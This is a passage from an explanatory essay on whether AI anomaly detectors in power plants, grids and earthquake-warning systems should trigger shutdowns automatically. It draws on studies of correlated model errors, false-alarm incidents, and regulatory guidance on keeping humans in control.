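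Engineers have long tried to avoid this by having separate teams write different programs for the same task. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that such programs often fail on the same inputs, partly because different people read an ambiguous specification the same way.

AI models seem to share this weakness. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems, then simulated majority votes among the programs (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all three. Suppose three AI detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors were independent, a two-out-of-three vote would miss 2.8%. With only 43% of that improvement, it would miss 6.9%.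 It is unknown whether the 43% figure, which comes from programming errors, also applies to missed attacks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Replacing the models in a vote with more accurate ones might therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that all the models make.

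*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Overlapping training data is one likely cause, and the paper suggests that the models learned much the same narratives and base rates from the internet. Similar fine-tuning and architectures are also possible causes, and the study did not separate their effects from those of the training data.

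Those studies used language models. Parrino and colleagues provide evidence more relevant to plant monitors, from 25 years of hourly data at the Blayais nuclear plant in France. Rivers carry dead leaves into the plant's cooling-water filters, and a clogged filter can force an emergency reactor shutdown. The researchers tested whether 29 anomaly detectors could give early warning from pressure, wind, water-level and river-flow data.

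Most of the detectors detected two of the six periods in which clogging had caused scrams, and few detected three of the other four. They also shared false alarms, including two that coincided with planned shutdowns of one reactor in July 2012 and July 2013. A majority vote would probably have kept those two, although anyone working at the plant would have known the reason for them. Averaging all 29 scores still performed better than most individual detectors, so combining models can be useful even when their errors overlap. EDF, which runs the plant, uses none of these methods in operation.

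*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues that designers should measure how often their models fail together instead of assuming different models fail independently. *VSCOUT* (2026) shows how a designer might do this for false alarms. Its detector raises an alarm when at least two of four indicators fire. Two indicators come from the same neural network and tend to fire together, so the paper supplements the calculated false-alarm rate with a check on data from normal operation.

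*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that voting among AI agents can't correct an error in evidence they all share. Pairing one AI detector with a mechanical pressure switch would probably make a plant's checks more independent than adding two more AI detectors.

### Reactors, power lines and earthquakes

Automatic protection worked at Blayais, where clogging led to 20 scrams between 1996 and 2021, or about one per reactor every five years. Outside the planned shutdowns, the false alarm raised by the most detectors came in March 2007, when high river flow followed by a strong tide made clogging likely. No scram followed, and Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have intervened in time. If so, a monitor able to act by itself would have shut down a reactor that staff were able to keep running.

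Power grids use relays that disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit. During the 2003 blackout, a relay disconnected a fourth high-voltage line in Ohio about 24 minutes after the third had failed. According to the US-Canada task force, there was no short circuit. The line was overloaded, and the high current and low voltage matched the relay's settings for a fault. Disconnecting the line protected it but set off the uncontrolled spread of the blackout, so a shutdown that is safe for one piece of equipment may not be safe for the system around it.

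Railways in Japan and California use earthquake warnings to slow or stop trains automatically. In August 2013, Japan's warning system combined the signal from a tiny earthquake with electrical noise from a seafloor instrument and reported a magnitude of 7.8. Trains, including some bullet trains, stopped and resumed service after a short delay.

ShakeAlert, the American earthquake warning system, issued a warning on 4 December 2025 for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. Five stations appeared to confirm the earthquake, but USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces their false readings to three separate problems. One communications fault corrupted the data from three stations, a fourth station had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city.

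The agency said the Nevada earthquake report was probably the first entirely false one it had ever issued (Reuters, *Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, 2025). One event is too few to estimate a rate, but the agency's statement suggests that such errors are rare.

USGS is changing how its software recognises false readings while trying to keep the warnings fast. Waiting for data from more stations would make false alerts less likely, but the strongest shaking travels about 10 km every three seconds. The people closest to the earthquake, where the shaking is usually worst, would lose their warning.

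### What rules and guidance require

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI directly influences equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice. They want plants to set performance limits below which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and to plan how staff would bypass a failed AI system. They also caution that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The guidance is voluntary, and its version history lists no revisions.

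The EU's AI Act does not ban automatic shutdowns, but it will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. The Act classes AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. Its preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so the Act may cover a monitor that prevents a tank from overflowing but not one that only looks for intruders. The Act is binding, but its main requirements for infrastructure don't apply yet.

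These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI safety components in products already covered by EU product-safety law, the law firm DLA Piper gives the date as 2 August 2028. Another firm, Linklaters, reports that the amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users, automates tasks or improves performance. That definition is used to identify high-risk products, and its effect on infrastructure monitors is less clear.

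Nuclear regulators have published principles for AI but few specific rules. The American, Canadian and British regulators issued a joint paper on AI in September 2024, but it contained no specific regulatory steps, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). A review of gaps in American guidance followed a month later. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the review's expectations include full testing of any AI used in a safety system, covering software malfunctions and whether the system fails safely. According to *GURU*, they also include the use of physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

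In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed Part 57, a licensing rule for very small reactors that would be much more open to automation. The NRC says it would let applicants include features for off-site or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that it could also allow one licensed operator to oversee several reactors. However, eligible designs must be able to prevent or limit accidents without active systems or human intervention, according to NRC slides. The proposal relaxes the need for an operator because the reactor's physics would limit the harm, so it implies little about how far the regulator trusts AI. Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in October 2026, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

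### Automatic action or a human decision?

Automatic systems are fast and don't get tired. They also avoid the mistake made by staff at Marshall, who explained away alarms. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling was running until operators cut it back.

Acting automatically to save time makes sense only when most activations are real. Suppose real dangers arise once in ten years at the plant with two-out-of-three voting. With one spurious trip in 99 years, about ten of every 11 shutdowns would be justified. If a needless shutdown costs $100,000, automatic action is worthwhile even if waiting for a person would add only about $10,000 of damage.

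An AI detector would need an extremely low false-positive rate to match this. If it makes a decision every 30 seconds and may cause only one false shutdown in ten years, it can raise a false alarm in no more than about one of every 10.5 million decisions made under harmless conditions. Axelsson's demanding target of 1 in 100,000 would allow about ten false shutdowns a year. The requirement is somewhat easier to meet if false alarms cluster, because 20 in a row would cause only one shutdown. Proving that the detector meets the ten-year limit would still take about 30 years of operation without a false shutdown, or one year at each of 30 very similar plants.

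People can contribute knowledge that the monitor lacks. They may know that a reactor is due to shut down, that a technician is working on a sensor or, as in Petrov's case, that an attack with five missiles would make little sense. This is a reason to warn a person instead of letting the monitor act, provided that the person has time to think and a source of information that doesn't pass through the monitor. Otherwise, the person can do little more than accept its warning.

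CISA and ASD's ACSC write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. An operator who has ten seconds to respond and only a red warning light for information can't usefully exercise that responsibility, so it falls on the people who chose the monitor's threshold, tested the system and decided what it may shut down.

Plants can also let AI request a shutdown without giving it the power to prevent one. A designer might give it that power by requiring an AI detector to agree before the two-out-of-three system acts, in order to reduce spurious trips. If the detector misses 20% of real dangers, the probability of failure on demand then rises from 0.13% to about 20%.

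When a threat develops more slowly, the monitor can warn a person first and act only if nobody responds. If the water in the imaginary tank will reach the top in ten minutes, the monitor can alert the operator at once and close the inlet after five minutes if she hasn't responded. She has time to look at the gauge and cancel a false alarm, and the plant won't flood if she misses the alert. This works for a tank whose inlet can safely stay closed for a while. It would be a bad design for a pump that supplies a hospital or cools a reactor, because stopping the pump is also dangerous.
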